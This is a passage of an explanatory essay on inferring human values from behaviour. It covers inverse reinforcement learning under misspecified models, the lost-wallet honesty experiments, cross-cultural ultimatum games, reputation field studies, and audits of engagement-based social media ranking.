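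The example shows one reason. If giving scored 0.02 above keeping, the woman would give 50.5% of the time, and if it scored 0.02 below, 49.5%. Her choices would be nearly the same in both cases even though her preferences were opposite. One such pair is enough to rule out a guarantee that has to hold for every reward function. The theorem shows that no such guarantee exists, but not that a learner will usually be wrong about people with strong preferences.

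Skalse and Abate get a similar result for the discount rate, which measures how much less someone cares about later rewards. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a level at which the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose a reward function gives someone 90 points for joining a gym and takes away 100 when the bill arrives a year later. If she values next year's points at 90% of this year's, the two cancel, and her behaviour does not reveal whether she cares about either joining or the bill. If she values them at 89%, joining is worth one point to her. If the amounts were 9,000 and 10,000 points instead, joining would be worth 100.

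Few people have wants this large that so nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided the true one is not ruled out too. A short list of motives rules out many strange possibilities, so it could make a learner less sensitive to errors about patience, but the woman's example showed what happens when the list is too short. Their later, longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them, so improving the models is worthwhile even without a guarantee.

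Mistakes about what a person knows cause similar trouble. If the woman turns down an appeal because she has read that the charity is under investigation, and the learner has no record of the article, she will seem not to care about the people the charity helps. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with medical decisions in mind, where a doctor may act on information that isn't in the file. The method searches for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, the doctor may have known something that the record left out. But a small change could also make a real mistake look optimal, so someone would still have to find out what the doctor saw.

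In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economic models of repeated choice use the same formula for probabilities, but attribute the apparent randomness to circumstances that the person can see and the researcher can't. On this reading, the 38% of occasions when the woman keeps her money are not lapses. She may have had rent due, for example. The predictions are the same under both readings, but an assistant that assumed lapses might remind her to give, while one that assumed unseen reasons would leave her alone.

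People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error assume people behave in a fixed way. Someone who gave to a badly run charity for a year before finding a better one did not want the first year's bad results. A value-learning system that weighted all her gifts equally would infer that she cared less about results than she does.

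A stable, well-fitting inferred reward does not show that the model of choice was right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when a person's behaviour comes from a different process from the one the learner assumes, the inferred reward can still be well defined, but it need not be the person's own.

### Noticing that something is missing

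A learner can sometimes detect that none of its hypotheses is right. Suppose the learner whose only feature is money sees equal numbers of chances to give and offers of free money. Her giving pushes its estimate of her weight on money below zero, and her taking free money pushes it above. The best-fitting weight is about 0.22, which predicts that she gives 45% of the time and takes free money 55% of the time. She actually does so 62% and 73% of the time, and the mismatch is clear after a few hundred choices.

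Bobu and colleagues turn this into a method by estimating β along with the reward, whereas most learners treat β as fixed. When the list of features is adequate, some reward function makes the person look fairly consistent, and the estimate of β is high. When a feature is missing, the person looks erratic under every reward function the learner considers, and the estimate is low. If the money learner fixes the size of its weight at 1 and estimates β, it gets 0.22, well below her true value of 1. A robot can respond to a low estimate by relying less on what it has inferred.

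The method would not have helped the learner that saw only gifts. That learner could describe her as disliking money and being a little careless, with a β of 0.5. The reputation learner would estimate a β of 1, which would give no reason for doubt. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise if the features it has explain the person's behaviour fairly well. The risk grows with richer sets of hypotheses, and only more, and more varied, input reduces it.

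Psychological assumptions can make a missing feature easier to notice. Suppose the designer had required the weight on money to be zero or higher, because almost everyone would take more money if they had to give up nothing else for it. For the learner that saw only gifts, the best fit would then be a weight of zero, which predicts giving 50% of the time. After about a hundred decisions, her actual rate of 62% would count against that prediction by odds of twenty to one. This modest assumption about human nature, which both families of theory accept, would let the designer see that the model fits poorly, where the learner would otherwise have been confidently wrong.

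Milli and colleagues propose a test that can work with a single choice. Suppose the woman can give nothing, one unit or two, and the second unit would do only half as much good as the first. By her own weights, one unit is best. But if money is the learner's only feature, a positive weight makes giving nothing best and a negative weight makes giving two units best. No weight makes one unit best, so if she gives one, that suggests the learner has left something out.

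In their version, a robot obeys its owner for the first ten orders. After each one, it checks whether the weights that best fit that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. A robot with the right features should almost always agree, so frequent disagreement suggests that its features are wrong. In that case, it keeps obeying instead of acting on its own theory of what the owner wants. In simulations, this did better than trusting the inferred weights when features were missing, and no worse when none were. As with the method based on β, the test becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, because a robot with many features will find weights that fit almost any order.

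Recent research has looked at features that are on the list but that people's behaviour says little about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to the person or they were busy keeping the cup upright. Their model gives each feature its own β:

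P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

The person's behaviour is the same whether they don't care about a feature (its w is zero) or care but weren't paying attention to it (its β is zero). Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot look for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, name them, and ask for new demonstrations with those features in mind.

The test involved 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the reward it learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, the learned reward got worse by 0.018. The improvement is small, and the test was favourable because the robot always named the right feature. The researchers had also told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so the study did not cover people who neglect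 a feature, such as the laptop, because they don't care about it.

The same ambiguity arises if some of the woman's donations carry her name and others do not. She may not care about publicity, or she may care a great deal and not have noticed that the website makes gifts anonymous by default. The learner could ask her, but people are less frank about wanting admiration than about practical details such as how far they were from a laptop. It would probably learn more by offering her a choice between a named gift and an anonymous one that does slightly more good.

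### What a broad list costs

If missing features do so much harm, a designer might include every want that any theory proposes and use the data to learn which ones matter. Milli and colleagues conclude from their simulations that "erring on the side of extra features is far better" than having too few. Robots with irrelevant extra features eventually did as well as robots with the right ones, while robots that lacked features sometimes did worse than if they had just followed orders.

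Their simulations favoured long lists, however, because they drew each feature at random and independently of the others, whereas real wants are correlated. Suppose the woman's learner has features for money, welfare and reputation, has seen only public gifts, and starts with the same prior for welfare and reputation, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It can infer only that the two weights add up to 1.5, so it estimates each at 0.75, however many more public gifts it sees. It predicts that she gives privately 44% of the time, which is closer to the true 62% than the reputation learner's 27%.

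The broad list does have one clear advantage here, which is that its learner can represent its uncertainty. Each weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the prediction for private gifts could plausibly range from 28% to 61%. The reputation learner had equally little information but no way to represent that uncertainty. An assistant that represents this uncertainty can ask, or put off any decision that depends on the answer.

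Long lists need more data even when the features do vary independently. Each weight adds its own error to the prediction. If the options differ by about one unit on each of k features, the uncertainty in the predicted difference between them after n choices is at least:

standard deviation ≥ 2 × √(k / n)

With a standard deviation of 0.5, a true 62% could easily be estimated as anything from 50% to 73%. Even that precision takes at least 32 choices with two features and 304 with Schwartz's nineteen values. Separating correlated values, such as benevolence and universalism, takes several times more choices.

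Checking which features a person has neglected can also take a lot of computation. Merker and colleagues' method compares every possible set of neglected features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets, so four features give 16 sets and nineteen give 524,288. They keep the list of features short by asking a language model which ones a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This is sensible for carrying coffee, but it reintroduces a theory of human motivation without stating it, and it could filter out the concern that makes a particular person unusual.

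Pooling many people's choices makes it feasible to estimate a long list of wants. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%. No individual could supply that much data about their own wants. A household assistant could start from what a large population wants and adjust for its user, but the population average would then be a strong prior, and the user might differ from it.

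A prior can also be stronger for some features than for others. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot has a strong prior for features that a person has taught it well and an uninformative one for features they neglected, and it assumes that probably irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of actions that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulations, this recovered people's wants up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. The benefit depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, it will tend not to ask about that feature when it should.

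A reasonable version of this for the woman's assistant would fix the direction of her weight on money, keep both welfare and reputation as possible motives, and stay uncertain about how much each contributes. This removes the worst errors in the example, but the assistant still needs to see varied choices. It would learn more about her motives from about eleven private decisions than from any number of public ones. Until it has seen some private decisions, it should leave her anonymous standing order in place.

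## Lost wallets, bargaining games and reported values

When a stranger hands a lost wallet to a hotel receptionist and leaves, the receptionist can keep it with little chance of being found out. This decision resembles the private gifts that the woman's assistant needed to observe. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues observed 17,303 such decisions in 355 cities across 40 countries.

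### More money, more reported wallets

Research assistants took wallets into banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices. They handed each one to an employee at the counter, said they had found it around the corner and were in a hurry, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards showing the owner's email address. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held local money worth US$13.45 after adjustment for purchasing power. The researchers then waited 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

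Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country had a statistically significant decrease. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing US$94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

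Few people expected this result. In a survey that offered a bonus for accuracy, 299 people predicted average American reporting rates of 73% with no money, 65% with the smaller sum and 55% with the larger. A separate group of 279 leading academic economists predicted 69%, 69% and 66%, and only 29% of them expected reporting to rise with the money. A designer who took a prior from either group would have wrongly assumed that money reduces reporting or barely affects it.

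Cohn and colleagues checked more mundane explanations for the effect of money. Security cameras, bystanders and state laws on lost property did not account for it. People in a survey did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet. Employees weren't emailing the owner and keeping the cash, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money.

The explanation they settled on combines concern for the owner with "theft aversion", a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. A simple version of their model is:

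R(report) − R(keep) = a(m + k) + t(m) − m − c

Here m is the money, k is what the key is worth to the owner, and c is the effort of writing an email. The weight a measures how much the finder cares about the owner's losses relative to their own gains, and t(m) is the discomfort of feeling like a thief. If people care less about strangers than about themselves, a is below 1. Each extra dollar then adds more to the finder's temptation than to their concern for the owner, so without t(m), reporting would fall as the money grows. Reporting can rise only if t(m) grows by more than 1 − a for each extra dollar.

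The evidence for concern for the owner is good. Wallets with a key were 9.2 percentage points more likely to be returned than wallets with the same money and no key, and a stranger's key is worthless to the finder. The evidence for theft aversion is less direct. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference. But the respondents were only imagining a wallet, and nobody asked the employees who received the real ones how they felt.

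The size of the increases also fits theft aversion. Under Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, the reward for reporting a wallet exceeds the reward for keeping it by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of wallets reported. In the three countries where the larger sum was tested, the first $13.45 raised this difference by about 0.61, but the next $80.70 raised it by only about 0.50. Taking any cash seems to matter more than the amount, and a fixed weight per dollar cannot reproduce that pattern. A learner whose only feature was the finder's own money would infer that receptionists dislike money.

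Front-desk staff may be expected to look after lost property as part of their job, though, so the results are weaker evidence of how a person would act after finding a wallet on an empty street.

### An unanswered email in China

The share of wallets reported ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and China came last. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that China's figure was low because the study counted only emails. They repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. According to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Most of the employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe.

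Yang and colleagues argued that people in collectivist cultures tend to look after a wallet until the owner comes, and reported that recovery was higher in more collectivist provinces. In *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn traced the second result to a mistake in the regression. The model included a separate term for every city alongside a measure of collectivism that differed only between cities, so it could not separate the effect of collectivism from other differences between cities. Changing the baseline city, which should make no difference, moved the coefficient on collectivism from 0.456 to −1.989. Without the city terms, the coefficient was 0.097 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues then tried 4,400 versions of the model, and none gave a significant result.

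They also doubt that safekeeping is as good a sign of honesty as an email. Among recovered wallets that had contained money, 13% were missing some of it when nobody had emailed, compared with 5% when someone had. With so few wallets, that gap could be due to chance (P = 0.07). But the replication changes how to interpret China's low score, because a low rate of emailing no longer implies that many people kept the wallets for themselves. It doesn't change the finding about money, since Chinese employees again sent more emails about wallets with money in them.

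In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) replaced the email address with a code that opened a page on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use daily. They handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing, and employees reported 59.3% of them. The original study found a rate of 7% for wallets without money in China, but Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the designs differed in several ways.

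In their online experiments, some people suspected a scam in which the owner claims the wallet had been full of cash and accuses the finder of taking it. The original model leaves out this motive for not reporting a wallet. People were more suspicious of a wallet with no money than of one with a lot, so part of money's effect in China could come from reassurance rather than a dislike of feeling like a thief. A message promising that the wallet was not a scam made people less willing to report it.

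A value learner watching these counters could not distinguish between a thief, a clerk who never uses email and a clerk who fears a trap, because none of them would contact the wallet's owner. Adding more values to its list would not help. Its mistake would be about what the clerks could easily do and what they believed, and neither family of theory supplies that information.

### Offers in fifteen small societies

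The wallets all went to counters in large cities. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues, reports experiments in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner rejects the division, both get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the partner to be the same, offers as little as possible.

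People did not play that way in any of the societies, but they differed from each other far more than university students do. Average offers ran from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, including very low ones, while the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often turned down offers of more than half.

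Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Together, these two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between the groups. The Lamalera need large crews to catch whales, and they divide the meat by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families mostly work alone. The exact share is unreliable because the researchers ranked the societies on both features by judgement and studied only fifteen of them. The individual differences they measured, such as wealth, age and sex, did not consistently predict how a person played.

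Players seem to have treated the game as a version of something they already knew. In New Guinea, accepting a large, unrequested gift puts you in the giver's debt, so refusing an offer of 60% makes sense. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game about contributing to a common pool, they named it after *harambee*, the custom of collecting money for projects such as a village school.

A proposer's offer depends on what they expect partners to accept, as well as on how much they care about fairness. Suppose a proposer has ten coins, and partners accept an offer of two coins 40% of the time but always accept five. A wholly selfish proposer would average 3.2 coins by offering two and 5 by offering five, so they would offer five. If partners accepted anything, the same person would offer one. Different expectations could therefore produce some of the range in offers even if proposers everywhere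 wanted the same things. Expectations cannot explain why responders reject offers, because rejecting an offer loses them money and gains them nothing from this partner.

So a designer should not give fairness one weight for the whole world. With a weight fitted to students, who usually offer 40–50%, a learner would infer that a typical Machiguenga proposer is unusually greedy and that a typical Lamalera proposer is giving money away by mistake. The players divided real money, so the games do not depend on how people use an answer scale, as the questionnaires on Schwartz's values do. But the games have a similar problem, because two groups that put the same weight on fairness may disagree on what the game is about. The weight applies to a person in a familiar kind of situation, so a learner has to identify which situation the person thinks they are in.

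### Names on a sign-up sheet

Supporters of a short list of evolved drives also have strong field evidence. *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013), by Yoeli, Rand and colleagues, describes their work with an electricity company that wanted customers to join a programme to prevent blackouts. Everyone benefits from a steady supply whether or not they join, so each household has a reason to let the neighbours join instead. According to the Harvard Gazette, the researchers posted sign-up sheets in apartment buildings. Some residents had to write their names, while others wrote only a code number that didn't identify them to their neighbours.

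Participation tripled when neighbours could see who had joined. The effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment the company had offered before. If few people join in either case, tripling the rate makes joining about 1.1 units (ln 3) more attractive when β = 1. Each sign-up does as much to prevent blackouts whether people sign by number or by name, so the difference separates concern for reputation from concern for others. The learner that saw only public gifts could not make this comparison.

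Yoeli and colleagues designed the experiment around indirect reciprocity, the theory that helping can evolve because people who see you help will treat you better later. Moshe Hoffman, one of the researchers, told TIME in *Reputation vs. Cash Rewards* that it is a puzzle how people evolved to cooperate at all. Reputation is part of the answer, and if cooperation evolved that way, people should have unconscious impulses to behave well when others are watching.

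The tripling is probably well above what a designer should expect elsewhere. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a 2018 meta-analysis, found that being observed had a small positive effect, which varied a good deal with the conditions. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers put up pictures of watching eyes. The pictures had no overall effect, but they give people less reason to behave well than neighbours they will keep meeting for years.

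A third as many people joined when the sign-up sheet showed only a number instead of their name. They may have wanted to prevent blackouts or to think of themselves as people who do, neither of which is a desire for their neighbours' approval.

### Motives that people hide from themselves

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson take the case for status much further in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people constantly judge each other's motives and punish selfish ones, so anyone who competes for status does better by hiding it. Drawing on the biologist Robert Trivers, they add that people hide a motive most easily when they don't know they have it. People therefore sincerely report kind or practical reasons for what they do, but often have other reasons as well. Simler and Hanson apply this argument to conversation, art, schooling, medicine, religion and politics. They also apply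 it to charity, noting that few donors give anonymously, that people give more when someone they know asks, and that most make little effort to find out which charities do the most good.

If they are right, asking people about their motives tells us almost nothing about whether they want status. Suppose 95% of people who give for status deny it, and 99% of people who give for other reasons deny it too. A denial then multiplies the odds of a status motive by 0.96, so it is very weak evidence. An admission multiplies them by five, but admissions are rare. This is a serious problem for a pluralist who wants to set a learner's prior from questionnaires, so experiments that vary the audience are more useful than further surveys.

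Their evidence on charity is less decisive than the evidence from the sign-up sheets. A donor who never compares charities could be showing off, but could also be busy, trusting or bad at arithmetic. Many of their examples also fit an explanation of why generosity evolved as well as they fit a claim about what the donor now wants. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the audience has gone for good. A hidden wish for status should then stop motivating generosity, whereas sympathy that evolved because it brought status should continue to motivate it.

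The wallet study also complicates the idea that people underrate selfishness. People who tried to predict the results overestimated how selfish others would be, because they expected self-interest to grow with the amount of money and gave little weight to theft aversion. People can have too high an opinion of themselves and still judge strangers too harshly. Designers of value-learning systems also judge strangers, so they should be wary of assuming that the less flattering motive is the real one.

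### What each theory would have ruled out

A finding supports a theory only if the theory would have been in trouble had the result gone the other way.

| Finding | Short list: status, safety, mates and kin | Pluralist list of values |
|---|---|---|
| Employees report more wallets when there is more money inside | Ruled out, unless the list gains an aversion to feeling like a thief | Allowed, not predicted |
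| Visible names triple sign-ups | Predicted | Allowed, through values such as face and achievement |
| Some people sign up by number only | Hard to explain | Predicted |
| Average offers run from 26% to 58% | Allowed only if weights or expectations vary | Allowed only if weights or expectations vary |

The claim that people pursue inclusive fitness itself does worst, since returning a stranger's cash with nobody watching is a plain loss. Defenders of a short list of motives can explain the wallet result, but only by adding an aversion to thinking of oneself as a thief. This aversion may well have evolved because ancestors who had it behaved well even when they wrongly believed they were alone, and others trusted them for it. Since it now works without an audience, a learner needs it as a separate feature.

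These results give pluralists little support either. Schwartz's theory doesn't fix how much weight anyone gives each value, so it rules out very little about wallets. Had reporting fallen as the money grew, pluralists could have used the theory to attribute the fall to people who value control of resources. A learner that assumes the theory can represent whichever result turns up, provided its prior is not so tight that a low-ranked value such as face can never account for a tripling.

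### From reported values to conduct

If a pluralist learner is to start from what people say they value, those reports have to predict what people do. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, tested this across countries by comparing the rates at which employees reported lost wallets with answers to several international surveys. One survey asks which qualities children should learn at home. In countries where the share of people choosing "tolerance and respect for other people" was one standard deviation higher, employees reported 10.2 percentage points more wallets. The corresponding differences were 9.5 points for trust in people in general and 6.8 points for a measure, taken from the moral foundations questionnaire, of how far people put universal moral values above loyalty to their own group.

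Self-reported altruism had no statistically significant link with wallet returns, and neither did self-reported reciprocity. The altruism measure combined people's stated willingness to give to good causes with how much of an unexpected €1,000 they said they would donate. Questions about what other people are like, or what children should learn, may give respondents less opportunity to flatter themselves. However, comparisons of countries are not direct evidence about individuals, and the outcome measured was still whether someone sent an email. Tannenbaum and colleagues report checks suggesting that email use does not explain the differences between countries, but the Chinese replication makes it hard to be confident that this holds for China.

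In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz listed everyday acts that mainly express one of the ten values, such as keeping customs on holidays for tradition or readily lending things to neighbours for benevolence. They compared individuals' values with how often those individuals reported doing these things. Further studies used ratings by partners and by peers. These outside ratings matter because someone who has just claimed to be helpful may also claim to lend things often.

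Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly. A learner would therefore get little help from a questionnaire in predicting benevolent behaviour, even though people in most countries rate benevolence as their highest value.

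To see what such correlations are worth, suppose that a value and a behaviour follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The probability that someone above average on the value is also above average on the behaviour is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.3 medium and one of 0.5 large. The formula gives 60% for a medium correlation and 67% for a large one, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for a prior but far too low for making decisions on someone's behalf.

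Later meta-analyses have examined the steps between values and behaviour. Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer (2013) pooled 91 samples from 31 countries and found that values predict attitudes more strongly in some cultures than in others. For instance, concern for other people's welfare correlated more strongly with fairness and environmental attitudes in individualist countries. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour shifted by only 0.36. Values are further removed from action than intentions are, so a value-learning system should assume that their link to behaviour is even weaker.

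Bardi and Schwartz suggest that some values predict behaviour poorly because of norms, which lead people to do what everyone around them expects whether or not they care about the value behind it. The choice model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one granddaughter puts a weight of 1 on tradition, another puts 0, and each decides every week whether to light a candle at the shrine. With β = 1 and no social pressure, they go 73% and 50% of the time. In a village where staying away would bring either of them 3 units of disapproval, they go 98% and 95% of the time. The gap in their behaviour shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, although their values haven't changed.

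A learner that began with even odds between the two accounts would need 99 consecutive visits in the village to reach odds of twenty to one that tradition matters to her. If she moved to a city where nobody knew her, eight consecutive visits would be enough.

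## Social media feeds that infer what users want

People mostly scroll through social media in private, so the posts they stop to read could seem a better guide to what they want than something they do in public, such as lighting a candle in front of the whole village. Social media companies rely on this idea. Their ranking systems learn from what each user clicks, watches and replies to in order to choose what to show them next.

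### From clicks to a score

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The system predicted how likely a user was to take each of several actions on a post, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains:

score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(retweet) + w₃P(reply) + …

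According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much.

Suppose a feed scores each post by multiplying the user's chance of liking it by 0.5, of retweeting it by 1 and of replying to it by 27, then adding the results. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying, the photo scores 0.087. A stranger's insult about the user's home town has no chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.55 and appears far above the photo.

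X released the code for a new feed-ranking system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that a neural network built on the Grok language model replaced the old hand-written rules. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system predicts 15 actions, including how long the user will look at a post and whether they will report it or block or mute its author. Users can register dislike by blocking an author, but an angry reply still counts in a post's favour.

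The formula looks like Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum for driving, but its features are the user's predicted actions, and engineers choose the weights instead of estimating them from behaviour. The system has no list of motives and treats a grateful reply the same as a furious one. Its theory of motivation is that users' attention shows what they want. The weights may also reflect the company's interests, but a weight of 27 on replies still works as an assumption about what users want to see.

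### Evolved biases in attention

Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, in *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks*, argue that attention is a skewed signal because people evolved a bias toward learning from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional ("PRIME") information. Brady writes in Scientific American that these biases were once useful because copying successful people saves effort, and noticing who breaks moral norms helps a community punish them and keep cooperating. On social media, however, people can fake prestige, and ranking systems that learn from attention fill feeds with moral and emotional posts because those posts hold people's attention.

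This is a claim about how people choose, and it uses evolution better than defining human values as adaptations does. A ranking system that treats attention as a measure of what users want assumes that b is zero for every post, where b is a push the user would disown, like the push toward cake felt by the man with early diabetes. Brady and colleagues' theory predicts which posts have a positive b, but not how large b is. We also can't use it to determine whether a particular user wants to see posts from their own side, since people can endorse a preference that evolution gave them.

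Brady proposes limiting how much PRIME content the systems amplify. In Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023), he said that this could in theory maintain engagement, and that users' experience "might actually improve".

### A user with two minds

A party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so a host who refills it because the guest seems to love chips could be making a mistake. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of social media around this example. They assume that the company wants only to benefit its users, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than pursuing profit.

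Each user in the model has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. After each post, system 2 stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, and the time spent on it would have been worth W elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, it wants to leave, but with probability p each post appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. For a user who opens the feed, the averages are:

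posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness". Suppose v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on system 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| No pull, more lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

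If a company makes its posts more moreish, visits lengthen from 10 posts to 19, but the benefit to the user falls from 10 to 1. If p rises above about 0.91, the benefit turns negative and the user suddenly quits, because System 2 decides whether to open the feed at all. If the company instead makes its posts interesting for longer, visits also lengthen, to 20 posts, but the benefit doubles. The company therefore cannot tell from the length of visits which change it has made.

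Removing all moreishness is not always best, because posts that appeal to system 1 may also be more valuable. If a post's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p, the user's benefit peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and the average visit lasts 12 posts. Engagement keeps growing until visits last nearly 30 posts, when the benefit has fallen to zero.

The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a normative assumption of this kind cannot be learned from behaviour, although most people who have eaten more than they meant to would probably accept it. A learner would do better to give more weight to whether people open the feed than to how long they stay. A longer list of values would not help if the learner still assumed that the user had chosen each post sensibly.

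### Auditing Twitter's feed

People might see angry posts because a ranking system exploits their biases or because they follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

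Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (by 0.17) and angrier, but also slightly happier.

Overall, users wanted to see the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06), but they wanted to see the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18). Attention was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and a company could easily mistake that extra time for approval.

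Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

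This complicates the argument about evolved biases. If people favoured their political in-group only by reflex, asking them to reflect should have weakened the preference. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to in-groups defined by race or religion, so people may endorse political loyalty more readily than loyalty to race or religion. The result may also reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Users might have welcomed polite opponents if the pool had included any. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the user's own side.

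The gap is larger when researchers compare feeds with users' values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who completed a survey of Schwartz's values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A system that treats engagement as a sign of approval would mistake this disagreement for approval.

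### Ranking posts by Schwartz's values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks posts by the values they express instead of by the actions users are predicted to take. The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of the nineteen values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 5 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 4.

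A score of 0 can mean either that a value is absent from a post or that the post contradicts it. A post mocking religious customs and a photo of a sandwich would both score 0 on tradition, so a user cannot rank the mocking post below the photo by giving tradition more weight.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other moved posts expressing one of their most important values to the top. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was about 90% for caring, 62% for independent action and 47% for avoiding upsetting people.

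In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, while those who changed several did so about 62% of the time. This is good evidence that the weights had a visible effect, at least when there were few of them. The experiment tested whether people could recognise their feed, not whether they were happier with it.

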